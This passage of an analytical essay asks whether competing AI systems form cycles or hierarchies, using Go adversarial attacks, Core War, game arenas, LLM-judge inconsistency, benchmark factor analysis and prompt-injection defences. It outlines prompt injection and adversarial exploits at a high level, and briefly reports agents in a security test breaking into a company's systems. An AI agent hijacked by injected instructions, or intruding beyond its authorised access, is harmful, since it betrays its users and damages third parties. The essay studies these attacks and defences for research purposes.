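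One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He would presumably beat the adversary too, as amateurs do. The loop therefore lasts only as long as nobody combines its members' strengths, since a player who does ranks above both KataGo and the adversary, and the three form a hierarchy.

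### Attempts to repair KataGo

Starting in December 2022, 0.08 percent of KataGo's training games began with the ring trick already under way. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game against the improved program. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47 percent of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three more thorough defences. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions, which by then included examples from newer adversaries. In the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another type, a vision transformer, in case the original design was the source of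 the weakness. They then trained new adversaries and let each defended program search 65,536 positions per move:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Continued training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some version of the ring. Another adversary found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. That adversary won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Human players can easily learn to avoid the ring, but the programs did not generalise from one version of it to the next.

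In the nine-round contest, each defended program generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and each new adversary generally beat all the earlier programs. If the two sides had been cycling, an old attack would have started to work again. The contest was therefore closer to an arms race, in which both sides improve.

Attackers could keep up using a modest amount of computing power. The ninth adversary took 26 percent as much computing power to train as its target. A separate adversary took less than 5 percent as much. It won 81 percent of its games when the target searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when the target searched 4,096.

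KataGo's developers knew about the weakness and patched it several times, but new adversaries kept beating the program. This makes it more plausible that a leading AI lineage would remain vulnerable to some counter. But the adversaries always trained against a frozen program, whereas a company could respond while an attack was being developed. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute.

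### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write programs called warriors that fight for control of a shared resource, one computer's memory. The last warrior running wins. The memory is a loop of cells, typically 8,000, that each hold one instruction. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can write anywhere in the memory, including over its opponent's code. A process stops if it executes an instruction called DAT, so players design warriors to put DATs where the opponent will execute them. A warrior can also start extra processes, and its opponent must then stop every one.

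There are three classic approaches. A *bomber* scatters DATs through the memory without looking for its opponent. A *replicator* copies itself to many locations. A *scanner* searches for its opponent and then attacks that spot. Players call them stone, paper and scissors, because each tends to beat one of the others:

- Replicators tend to survive bombers, because they make new copies faster than random bombs destroy them.
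- Scanners tend to beat replicators, because they can aim at the copies.
- Bombers tend to beat scanners, which are usually larger targets and waste time attacking decoys.

These are only tendencies, and a warrior can combine approaches.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. They tested each version in battle and kept the best warrior of each type, to avoid settling on one approach too early. They defined the types by how many processes a warrior started and how much memory it used.

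In their first experiment, they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of the human-written warriors, 89 percent lost to at least one evolved warrior, while an average warrior that the model wrote in a single attempt beat only 1.7 percent. But each evolved warrior on its own beat or tied with only about 28 percent. As in Go, a modest search found a counter to almost any opponent, but the counter usually did poorly against the others.

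The second experiment turned this search into a series of rounds, with 96 runs each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the model evolved a new champion to do well against previous champions. The researchers varied how many predecessors each new champion faced, from only the latest to the last ten, and then looked for cycles of three champions from different rounds. The total number of cycles was 77 percent lower when new champions trained against ten predecessors than against one.

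Much of this reduction follows from the design. A champion that trains only against its immediate predecessor may lose to an older one, which closes a loop. If every champion beat all its predecessors, there could be no cycles, because the later of any two would always win. Kumar and colleagues chose the method partly to avoid cycles, and the 77 percent reduction shows that it largely achieved that aim. Some cycles remained, perhaps because the champions trained in battles with several warriors, while the count of cycles used one-on-one battles.

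The method also never updates old champions, whereas a company that loses market share can improve its product and compete again. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve together in future work, which would better test whether cycles persist when every competitor can respond.

The champions also became more general over the rounds, beating or tying with a growing share of 317 human warriors they had not trained against. One evolved warrior beat 80 percent of human-written warriors and tied with another 4 percent. Champions from different runs became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, although their code remained just as varied. This suggests Core War may have one good all-round strategy, which would favour a hierarchy. But this convergence was weak. It appeared only when the researchers combined many runs, and at the observed rate, full convergence would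 take an exponentially large number of rounds.

### CodeClash

The warriors in that study all came from one language model. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compared eight leading models of 2025 by having them write programs that competed against each other in six games, including Core War, poker and the tank battle RoboCode. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each game, 1,680 in all. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and before each round the models could study the results so far and revise their code.

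No model led in every arena. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating and came first in three arenas, but came fourth in poker. OpenAI's GPT-5 led in poker and RoboCode, and OpenAI's o3 led in Halite, a game of gathering resources and taking territory. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, was second in poker and last in Core War.

Elo ratings place all the models on one scale, so they cannot reveal a cycle within an arena. But a cycle can arise across arenas even if each arena has a strict ranking. The ratings of the top three models in three of the arenas are an example:

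| Arena | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core War | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1641) | o3 (1348) | GPT-5 (1199) |
| Halite | o3 (1576) | GPT-5 (1522) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1408) |
| RoboCode | GPT-5 (1409) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1361) | o3 (1338) |

Suppose a customer compares two models at a time and picks the one with the higher rating in most of these arenas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beats o3, o3 beats GPT-5, and GPT-5 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5, each by two arenas to one. The example is hand-picked, and some of the gaps are small. The cycle also disappears when all six arenas are counted, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each lead the other in three. But the example shows how AI systems could form a cycle without any of them having a special trick against another, as long as they have different strengths and customers weigh several tasks.

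A separate test suggests a cycle within Core War. Yang and colleagues ranked 264 human-written warriors from weakest to strongest and had four of the models try to beat them in order. GPT-5 mini got furthest, to number 260, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only to number 205. GPT-5 mini therefore beat the human warrior that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated far higher in contests between models. If all three results are reliable, they form a cycle.

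These results may not be reliable, because the scores are the best of five runs, and most runs ended when a model failed to win the last round against an opponent, often after doing well in earlier rounds. The two tests ranked these four models in nearly opposite orders, both in Core War and in RobotRumble, the other arena with a human ladder, so success against other models was evidently a poor predictor of success against human-written programs. Yang and colleagues, however, call the rankings from the two tests broadly consistent.

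Adding competitors made the contests less predictable. When six models competed at once in Core War, the winner changed from one round to the next 48 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent with two models. A rock-paper-scissors cycle could cause such changes, but so could having more rivals with a chance of winning. The overall ranking stayed much the same.

The models were also poor at finding counters. After losing one round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next less than a third of the time, although it won 71 percent of rounds overall. After five losses in a row, its chance of winning the next round was below 15 percent, and every other model's was below 10 percent. Some of this drop occurs because losses tend to come against stronger opponents. But Yang and colleagues also found that most models misread the results or changed their code without testing it. In Digital Red Queen, a smaller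 model regularly found counters because the researchers' software tested its many attempts and kept the ones that worked. A losing lineage's ability to find a counter may therefore depend as much on how its developers organise the search as on the model.

### From fixed rules to open competition

A program can win a game without displacing its opponent. KataGo lost thousands of games to the adversary without losing any users or computing power, and each new game started from an empty board. Go players use KataGo to practise and to analyse their games, and the adversary could not replace it because it loses to amateurs. Core War is closer to displacement because its warriors fight over memory, but each contest also starts afresh. In a market, the winner of one round may have more money and computer chips for the next.

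Fixed rules also protect the adversary program that beats KataGo, because KataGo cannot avoid playing it or block access to its own network. An AI company, by contrast, can cut off a rival's access to its models, copy the rival's methods or buy the rival.

But open competition also gives a challenger more ways to attack. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be one of the easiest settings for making an AI system robust. It has few legal moves, the programs are far better than any human, and a program can become harder to exploit without playing worse. If developers cannot remove every weakness in Go programs, they will probably find it harder to do so in a contest where rivals can compete on price, speed, security and much else.

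It is also unclear whether cycles would become rarer as AI lineages improve. The spinning-top hypothesis is about games that people choose to play because they enjoy them, so it may not apply to competition between AI companies. Companies that divide a budget among several products face a problem more like Blotto, where cycles became more common as play improved.

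## Head-to-head results and benchmark scores of language models

Language models now play one another at games as different as chess and Werewolf, and developers give them many of the same tests. Both kinds of results can help test the second premise, that AI lineages form a cycle. But cycles can also appear by chance, so we first need to work out how often that happens.

### Cycles that come from chance

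If three models are equally good and luck decides each pairing, they form a cycle one time in four. Ten such models form 120 sets of three, so they would produce 30 three-member cycles on average.

Real differences in strength make false cycles rarer but don't eliminate them. Suppose A wins 55 percent of its games against B, B wins 55 percent against C, and A wins 60 percent against C. A is the strongest and C the weakest, but the results will look like a cycle about one time in nine after 40 games per pair, and about one time in 2,000 after 400.

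A win rate near one half has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of games. A hundred games give a margin of 10 percentage points, 400 give 5, and 10,000 give 1. To confirm a cycle among three models, a researcher needs all three win rates to exceed one half by more than this margin. If each model wins 55 percent of its games against the next, the researcher needs about 1,200 games per pair to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the cycle.

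Too few games can also hide a cycle. If three models form a cycle in which each beats the next 60 percent of the time, playing one game per pair will produce a hierarchy 72 percent of the time.

In *LM Fight Arena*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2025) had six models play the fighting game *Mortal Kombat II*, with one match per pair. The results formed a perfect hierarchy, in which each model beat every model ranked below it. Zheng and colleagues warn that single matches limit confidence in the results. Still, six equal models would produce a perfect hierarchy only 2 percent of the time, so some of the models were almost certainly better than others. The tournament is much weaker evidence against a cycle of three models in which each model beats the next only slightly more often than it loses.

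### Werewolf

Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind helped build, offers far more games. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to compare leading models from five companies at chess, poker and Werewolf. The models were those available in February 2026.

Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. By day the surviving players argue about who the werewolves are and vote to exile a suspect. The villagers win if they exile both werewolves, and the werewolves win if they equal the villagers in number.

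Eight models played 31,472 games of Werewolf. Werewolf is a team game without one-on-one matches, so the researchers compared each pair of models by counting how often one did better than the other in the same game. The results formed a strict hierarchy with no cycles, with Gemini 3 Pro at the top and GPT-5 mini at the bottom.

The researchers then tested how much this depended on the number of games. They drew 1,000 random samples from the results, each as large as the original set, and found an average of 0.047 cycles per sample. When each sample had only 1,000 games, the average rose to 2.048. A smaller tournament among the same models would therefore probably have produced a cycle or two that a reader could easily have mistaken for real.

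This is the best evidence so far of a hierarchy among leading language models, but the counting method may hide some cycles. A model counts as doing better than another when its team wins and the other's loses, which also depends on six other players. If a model had a weakness that only one rival could exploit, the other players' influence on the result would make that weakness harder to detect.

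Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also tried to rank the 28 possible partnerships of two models, but the results were inconclusive, partly because 48 percent of the possible comparisons between partnerships had no data. It is still unknown whether teams of models form cycles, even in this game.

### A probable loop in poker

Poker allows a more direct test because the models played one-on-one. Each pair played 20,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em, in episodes of 100 hands. They played every sequence of cards twice, swapping seats the second time, so that neither benefited from better cards. The models saw each other's cards after every hand, so they could learn an opponent's habits and adapt.

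GPT-5.2 beat all nine rivals, winning between 57 and 76 percent of its matches against each, so it cannot be part of a rock-paper-scissors cycle. OpenAI's o3 lost only to GPT-5.2, so it cannot be part of one either. Any cycle must be among the other eight models.

GPT-5 mini is the most promising candidate for a rock-paper-scissors loop. It lost far more chips than any other model and lost seven of its nine pairings by wide margins, but it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65 percent of matches and Gemini 3 Flash in 55 percent. Of the seven models that beat it, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 could still be part of a loop. There is a loop if either Gemini model beat any of these five.

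Two other results make this likely:

- Grok 4 won only three of its nine pairings. One win was against GPT-5 mini, and it lost to GPT-5.2 and o3, so it won only two of the remaining six. Unless those two wins were against precisely the two Gemini models, at least one Gemini model beat or tied Grok 4. If one beat it, then GPT-5 mini beats that Gemini model, which beats Grok 4, which beats GPT-5 mini.
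- Gemini 3 Flash won chips overall. If there were no loop, it must have lost or tied eight of its nine pairings and still made a profit.

The models' playing styles suggest how such a loop could work. When GPT-5 mini was first to act, it raised with 98 percent of its hands. The two models it beat, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, folded to a first raise 44 and 34 percent of the time, while no other model exceeded 25 percent. Constant raising works against players who fold easily, but it works badly against Grok 4, which re-raised 57 percent of the time when facing a first raise and won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini. A cautious player who waits for strong hands might in turn do well against Grok 4's re-raising, which would complete the loop.

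Some of these links may be weak. If a "match" is one episode of 100 hands, each pair played 200 matches, and the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. In that case, GPT-5 mini's 65 percent against Gemini 3 Pro is a clear win, but its 55 percent against Gemini 3 Flash could be luck. However, Gemini 3 Pro lost chips overall, so it is less likely than Gemini 3 Flash to have beaten one of the five stronger models. The results probably contain a loop, but it is less certain that the loop would reappear in a rematch.

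A loop in matches won may not be a loop in chips won. A model that wins 55 matches by 100 chips each and loses 45 by 200 chips each has won most of its matches but is 3,500 chips behind. Grok 4 had the third-highest winnings of the ten models despite losing or tying six of its nine pairings, because it won heavily against the opponents it beat. Chips are the better measure for studying displacement, because a competitor's share of a resource depends on how much it gains from each contest as well as how often it wins.

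If the loop is real, poker has a clear best player with a cycle below it, roughly as the spinning-top hypothesis predicts.

### Different games, different leaders

Within each game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found large differences in strength, but the order changed from one game to another. Eight models played all three:

| Model | Chess (of 11) | Poker, by chips (of 10) | Werewolf (of 8) |
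|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

In chess, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 316 points above third-placed o3, which implies an expected score of about 86 percent against o3. Each pair played only 40 games, which is enough to separate models this far apart but not models as close as the two Gemini models. The weakest models also made many illegal moves, with DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needing more than five retries per game. Losing track of the board puts a model at a disadvantage against any opponent, so weaknesses of this kind produce a hierarchy.

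Despite reversals between the three games, the eight models form a hierarchy when the games are considered together, rather than a cycle like the one in the CodeClash example in the previous section. This counts one model as better than another if it ranks higher in at least two of the three games. From best to worst, the order is Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro comes first despite its poor poker results because it leads in both of the other games. Another choice of games could give a different result.

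A small change to a game can change how models rank. In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a league of six open models in a game where crewmates complete tasks while impostors try to stop them. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 ranked third, fourth and fifth as crewmates on a small map, but their order reversed on a larger one. Some of this reversal may be noise, because impostors won about 93 percent of all games and the crewmates' ratings therefore rest on few wins.

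### Cycles that come from the judge

Requests such as "write a polite complaint" have no rules that determine a winner, unlike chess and poker, so developers often ask another language model to judge which of two answers is better. If the verdicts form a cycle, the judge may be the cause, even if the models could be ranked.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often a language model's judgments of other models' answers are inconsistent with any ranking. For each request in AlpacaEval, a widely used set, they had the judge compare every pair of answers from three models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were inconsistent for about 4 percent of requests when the three models differed greatly in quality and 8.5 percent when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent whichever models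 were competing, close to the 25 percent expected from coin tosses.

GPT-3.5-Turbo judged answers mostly by their position. For more than 96 percent of requests, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4-Turbo had the same bias to a lesser degree. Asking it for each verdict twice, once with the answers in each order, and averaging the results reduced its inconsistent verdicts by 17 to 44 percent compared with using a random order.

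When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, some cycles remained even when the order of the answers made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's unstated criteria may produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern when answers are similar in quality. For example, a judge might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for completeness. Telling the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but produced more cycles.

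These cycles almost disappear when the researchers rank models instead of single answers. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the requests, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and found no cycles. A few appeared when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair only once, in a random order. There were also milder inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. A consistent judge would have given GPT-4-Turbo the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus, but its answers won 72 percent of the time.

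*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68 percent of answers belonged to a group that could not be ranked consistently. The method counts every answer in such a group, and the groups can be large because many models answered each request. It also treats a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as a tie, and ties can link answers into a group without a strict cycle. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three count. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 4 to 8.5 percent for GPT-4-Turbo. When Yu and colleagues removed the inconsistent verdicts from a smaller judge's training data, its rate fell from 64 to 51 percent, so training data explains at least part of the problem.

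A cycle that comes from the judge is an error if the goal is to measure capability. It might still be relevant to whether one system displaces the others, because customers also judge systems. Their preferences could form a cycle even if each buyer chose sensibly, as in the CodeClash example. But the cycle would have to persist when averaged over many buyers and tasks, and GPT-4-Turbo's cycle did not persist under averaging.

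### One general factor in benchmark scores

Most comparisons of language models come from benchmarks, which are standard tests given to each model separately. If general ability largely determined a model's score on every benchmark, models would be less likely to have the differing strengths that a cycle requires.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was nearly as strong between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category.

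Researchers summarise this pattern with *principal component analysis*. It finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures the most variation between models, called the first component, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If the first component captures nearly all the variation, one number describes a model's scores almost completely.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half the variation in scores across a diverse set of benchmarks, including agentic tasks, where a model operates a computer or works through a long job. Other analyses put the share higher. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a leaderboard from July 2026 and counted the same model at different effort settings as separate configurations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five well-known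 tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger set of models and factor analysis, a related method.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Created in 2023 or later | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
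| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The shares differ partly because they come from different benchmarks. Scores on five tests of similar skills can diverge less than scores on a set that also covers vision and computer use. The statistical method also affects the shares. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared between benchmarks, whereas factor analysis allows each benchmark its own measurement error.

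Release dates also inflate the general factor. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years will show strong agreement between benchmarks even if models of the same age have quite different strengths. Zhu found that release date explained about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from about 75 to 60 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to cycles, because a lineage's rivals are mostly recent models.

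Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened over time. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released from September 2024. Krakauer links the fall to the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. But the later group contains only four models, and many scores were close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to measure. The fall is therefore weak evidence of a trend, though the analysis is worth repeating with more data.

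### What the second factor captures

In Epoch AI's analysis, models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models had the five highest scores and OpenAI's models had the five lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

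Krakauer's second component accounted for 7 percent of the variation and divided the tests differently, with school-level arithmetic and short coding problems on one side and advanced mathematics and science on the other. Since the second factor differs between the two analyses, it probably depends on which benchmarks the researchers include.

There may be more than one extra factor. Using a standard statistical rule, Zhu found only one factor worth keeping, then tried to predict models' scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Three factors predicted these scores slightly better than one with the simpler prediction methods, which were also the most accurate, but one factor did better with two methods based on decision trees. One factor therefore summarizes a model well, but it probably leaves out some real differences.

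Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so developers can only improve a model at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve each one. Existing scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

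The difference matters for cycles. If the general factor is deep, lineages could hardly specialise, and the one with the most general ability would tend to win everywhere. If it is contingent, a company with a limited budget has to choose which abilities to improve, so rivals could end up with different strengths. The factor could then shrink quickly if companies stopped pursuing the same abilities.

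### How much room this leaves for cycles

A simple calculation shows how far a general factor restricts cycles. Suppose that a different benchmark decides each of the three pairings: coding for A against B, mathematics for B against C, and vision for C against A. Suppose also that scores follow a bell curve and that every two benchmarks have the same correlation, r. The chance that three randomly chosen models form a cycle is then

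1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(r/2)

The chance that three models form a cycle is one in four if their abilities at different tasks are uncorrelated, as when coin tosses decide each pairing, and zero if they are perfectly correlated. Between these extremes, a model that is good at one thing is usually good at the others, so it tends to win both its pairings or lose both, whereas a cycle requires each model to win one and lose one.

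| Correlation between benchmarks | Chance that three models form a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.48 | 13% |
| 0.79 | 6% |
| 1 | 0% |

The correlation of 0.79 is the average on Zhu's leaderboard. The 0.48 comes from a study Zhu cites of another leaderboard, where correcting for differences in scale between models lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Ten models form 120 sets of three, so even at a correlation of 0.79 they would contain about seven cycles on average. This estimate assumes that each pairing depends on a different skill, which makes cycles more likely. If the same mixture of skills decided every pairing, there would be no cycles at any correlation.

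Some published scores cannot show a cycle among models even if one exists. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty. Benchmark scores fit this assumption well, which is evidence for a general factor, but the index would rank the models in a single order even if the fit were poor. As noted earlier, the same is true of Elo ratings. According to the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Elo ratings measure the chance of beating others and do not translate into anything else.

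The more serious limitation is that benchmarks test each model alone. They can measure how well it writes code or solves equations, but not whether a particular rival can exploit its habits. Gemini 3 Pro would be expected to outscore GPT-5 mini on most benchmarks, and it finished well above GPT-5 mini in chess, Werewolf and total poker winnings, yet it lost about two-thirds of their poker matches. The Go programs in the previous section are a more extreme case. A test of ordinary Go problems would rank KataGo first, a human amateur second and the adversary last, and would not show that the adversary beats KataGo.

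## Whether capability, cost, speed and defence can form a cycle

One AI lineage may do better work, another may be cheaper, a third faster and a fourth harder to attack. These differences can form a cycle only if different qualities decide different match-ups and no lineage has all of them.

### Why a single scoring formula rules out a cycle

Give each lineage X four scores, x₁ to x₄, for capability, cheapness, speed and defence. Suppose that the lineage with the higher weighted sum S(X) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ wins every contest, and that the weights never change. The proof that there is no cycle takes two lines:

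1. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then S(A) > S(B) > S(C) > S(A).
2. No number is greater than itself, so this is impossible.

The same argument applies to longer loops and to any formula that scores a lineage only on its own qualities. It also holds when luck affects the results, provided that the lineage with the higher score wins more often than it loses. A cycle therefore requires contests in which how much each quality matters depends on the opponent.

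Setting one side's attack against the other's defence sounds as if it should be enough, but often it isn't. Let p be a lineage's attack strength and d its defence. Suppose A's damage to B is p(A) − d(B), and whoever does more damage wins. A then beats B when

p(A) − d(B) > p(B) − d(A)

This inequality rearranges to p(A) + d(A) > p(B) + d(B), so the lineage with the higher total wins and the result is again a hierarchy. Multiplying A's attack by B's vulnerability also produces a hierarchy, because the lineage with the higher ratio of attack to vulnerability wins.

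A cycle can arise when there is a threshold below which an attack fails completely and above which it gets through, because the same defence may then be decisive against one rival and a wasted expense against another.

### Four lineages that each win on most axes

Another way to get a cycle is to count axes instead of adding up scores. Here are four lineages, with 4 as the best score:

| Lineage | Capability | Cheapness | Speed | Defence |
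|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Four lineages can form a cycle if the one that is better on most axes wins. Suppose A is better than B on everything except cost, B is better than C on everything except speed, C is better than D on everything except defence, and D is better than A on everything except capability. Then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three axes to one. A and C tie, as do B and D.

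The voting rule is artificial because it ignores margins. In each of the four contests, the winner is ahead by one point on three axes and behind by three on the fourth. Every lineage's scores add up to 10. If buyers cared slightly more about capability than about the other axes, the weighted sums would rank the lineages A, B, C, D, even though D beats A under the voting rule.

The rule would make more sense if customers fell into four equal groups, each interested in one axis. With only A and B on sale, three groups would choose A. But B would keep the fourth, so A would not displace B unless B needed more than a quarter of the market to cover its costs. With all four lineages on sale, each group would choose the one that scores 4 on its axis, and every lineage would have a quarter of the customers. They would coexist because they had separate niches, without a cycle.

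### An AI version of the colicin cycle

The bacterial cycle of toxin producer, sensitive strain and resistant strain is a better model, because the toxin provides a threshold. In an AI version, an attacking lineage can break into rivals' systems, a cheap lineage has no protection, and a hardened lineage pays for protection but cannot attack. Suppose an attacker takes over the business of any rival it can break into, and that customers otherwise choose the cheaper of two lineages. With some invented prices:

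| Lineage | Can attack | Resists attack | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Yes | $1.50 |
| Cheap | No | No | $1.00 |
| Hardened | No | Yes | $1.20 |

The attacker breaks into the cheap lineage's systems, the cheap lineage charges less than the hardened one, and the hardened lineage resists the attacker and charges less than the attacker does.

A change in one price can break this loop. If the hardened lineage also charged $1.00, it would lose to nobody. If it charged $1.60, the attacker would undercut it and so beat both rivals. The cycle therefore needs several things to be true:

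- Attacks take business away from undefended rivals.
- Hardening stops most attacks.
- Hardening costs something.
- The ability to attack costs more than hardening does.
- Other differences between the lineages are too small to outweigh these costs.

There is little evidence that attacks take business away. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI agents taking a security test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This shows that AI agents can attack a real company, but the attack was not an attempt to win customers. A company that deliberately attacked its rivals would risk prosecution. Some risk would help the cycle by making attacks expensive, but if the law deterred every attack, nothing in the cycle would beat the cheap lineage.

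### Whether hardening works, and what it costs

Most research on hardening AI agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. Defences vary enormously in cost. *AttriGuard* (2026) compared the delay that several of them cause:

| Type of defence | Time taken, compared with no defence |
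|---|---|
| Filters that screen incoming text | About the same, sometimes less |
| AttriGuard, which checks what prompted each action | About 3 times as long |
| Systems that isolate the agent from untrusted text | 10 to 100 times as long |

Developers can sometimes make a defence cheaper to run by accepting a slower one. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) presents a defence that uses less than half as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as three of its competitors, but takes longer than one of them. *AgentSys* (2026) claims the best security and usefulness among the defences it compared, while using about as many tokens as other system-level defences. Both papers test their own designs against older ones, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

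Hardening can also make an agent less capable. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most cannot handle tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way. If a user asks an agent to carry out the requests in a colleague's email, a defence that ignores all instructions in emails makes the task impossible. Some defences avoid this by asking a person for permission, but then the agent no longer works on its own.

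This trade-off may not be permanent. *RAISED* (2026) describes a way to train resistance into the model itself. With Google's Gemma model on AgentDojo, a standard test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.5 to 1.0 percent, and the agent completed 84.5 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.5 percent before. A rival training method, SecAlign++, gave similar protection, but on a second set of ordinary tasks the agent completed 45.6 percent with SecAlign++ and 60.0 percent with RAISED. The trade-off therefore depends partly on the training method. If other developers can match RAISED's result, hardening will involve almost no trade-off, and the cheap lineage will lose its advantage over the hardened one.

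A defence that stops the attacks in a test may still fail against new ones. KataGo's defences, for example, failed when researchers trained new adversaries. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents that defend ordinary software. The paper examines 524 periods in which a defence had stopped the original attack and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them, or 18 percent, another attack succeeded. The periods have overlapping origins, so 18 percent is not a general failure rate. But this result shows why the "resists attack" column in the table above should probably contain percentages instead of "yes" and "no".

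A partly effective defence need not break the cycle. The hardened lineage can lose some business to attacks and still outgrow the attacker if its price advantage is large enough. But each attack that gets through makes this harder, so the cycle works best when hardening is effective and adds only a small cost.

### Whether cheap or fast models give up capability

If better models always cost more, buyers would face a trade-off between price and capability. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, provide a good test. They planted security flaws in real software and asked eleven models to find and repair them without any hint of what or where they were. Each model had four attempts at each of 250 tasks. Five of the eleven show the pattern:

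| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in four | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |
| Grok 4.7 | 54.7% | 71.2% | $2.97 |
| GLM 5.3 | 42.0% | 63.6% | $0.58 |

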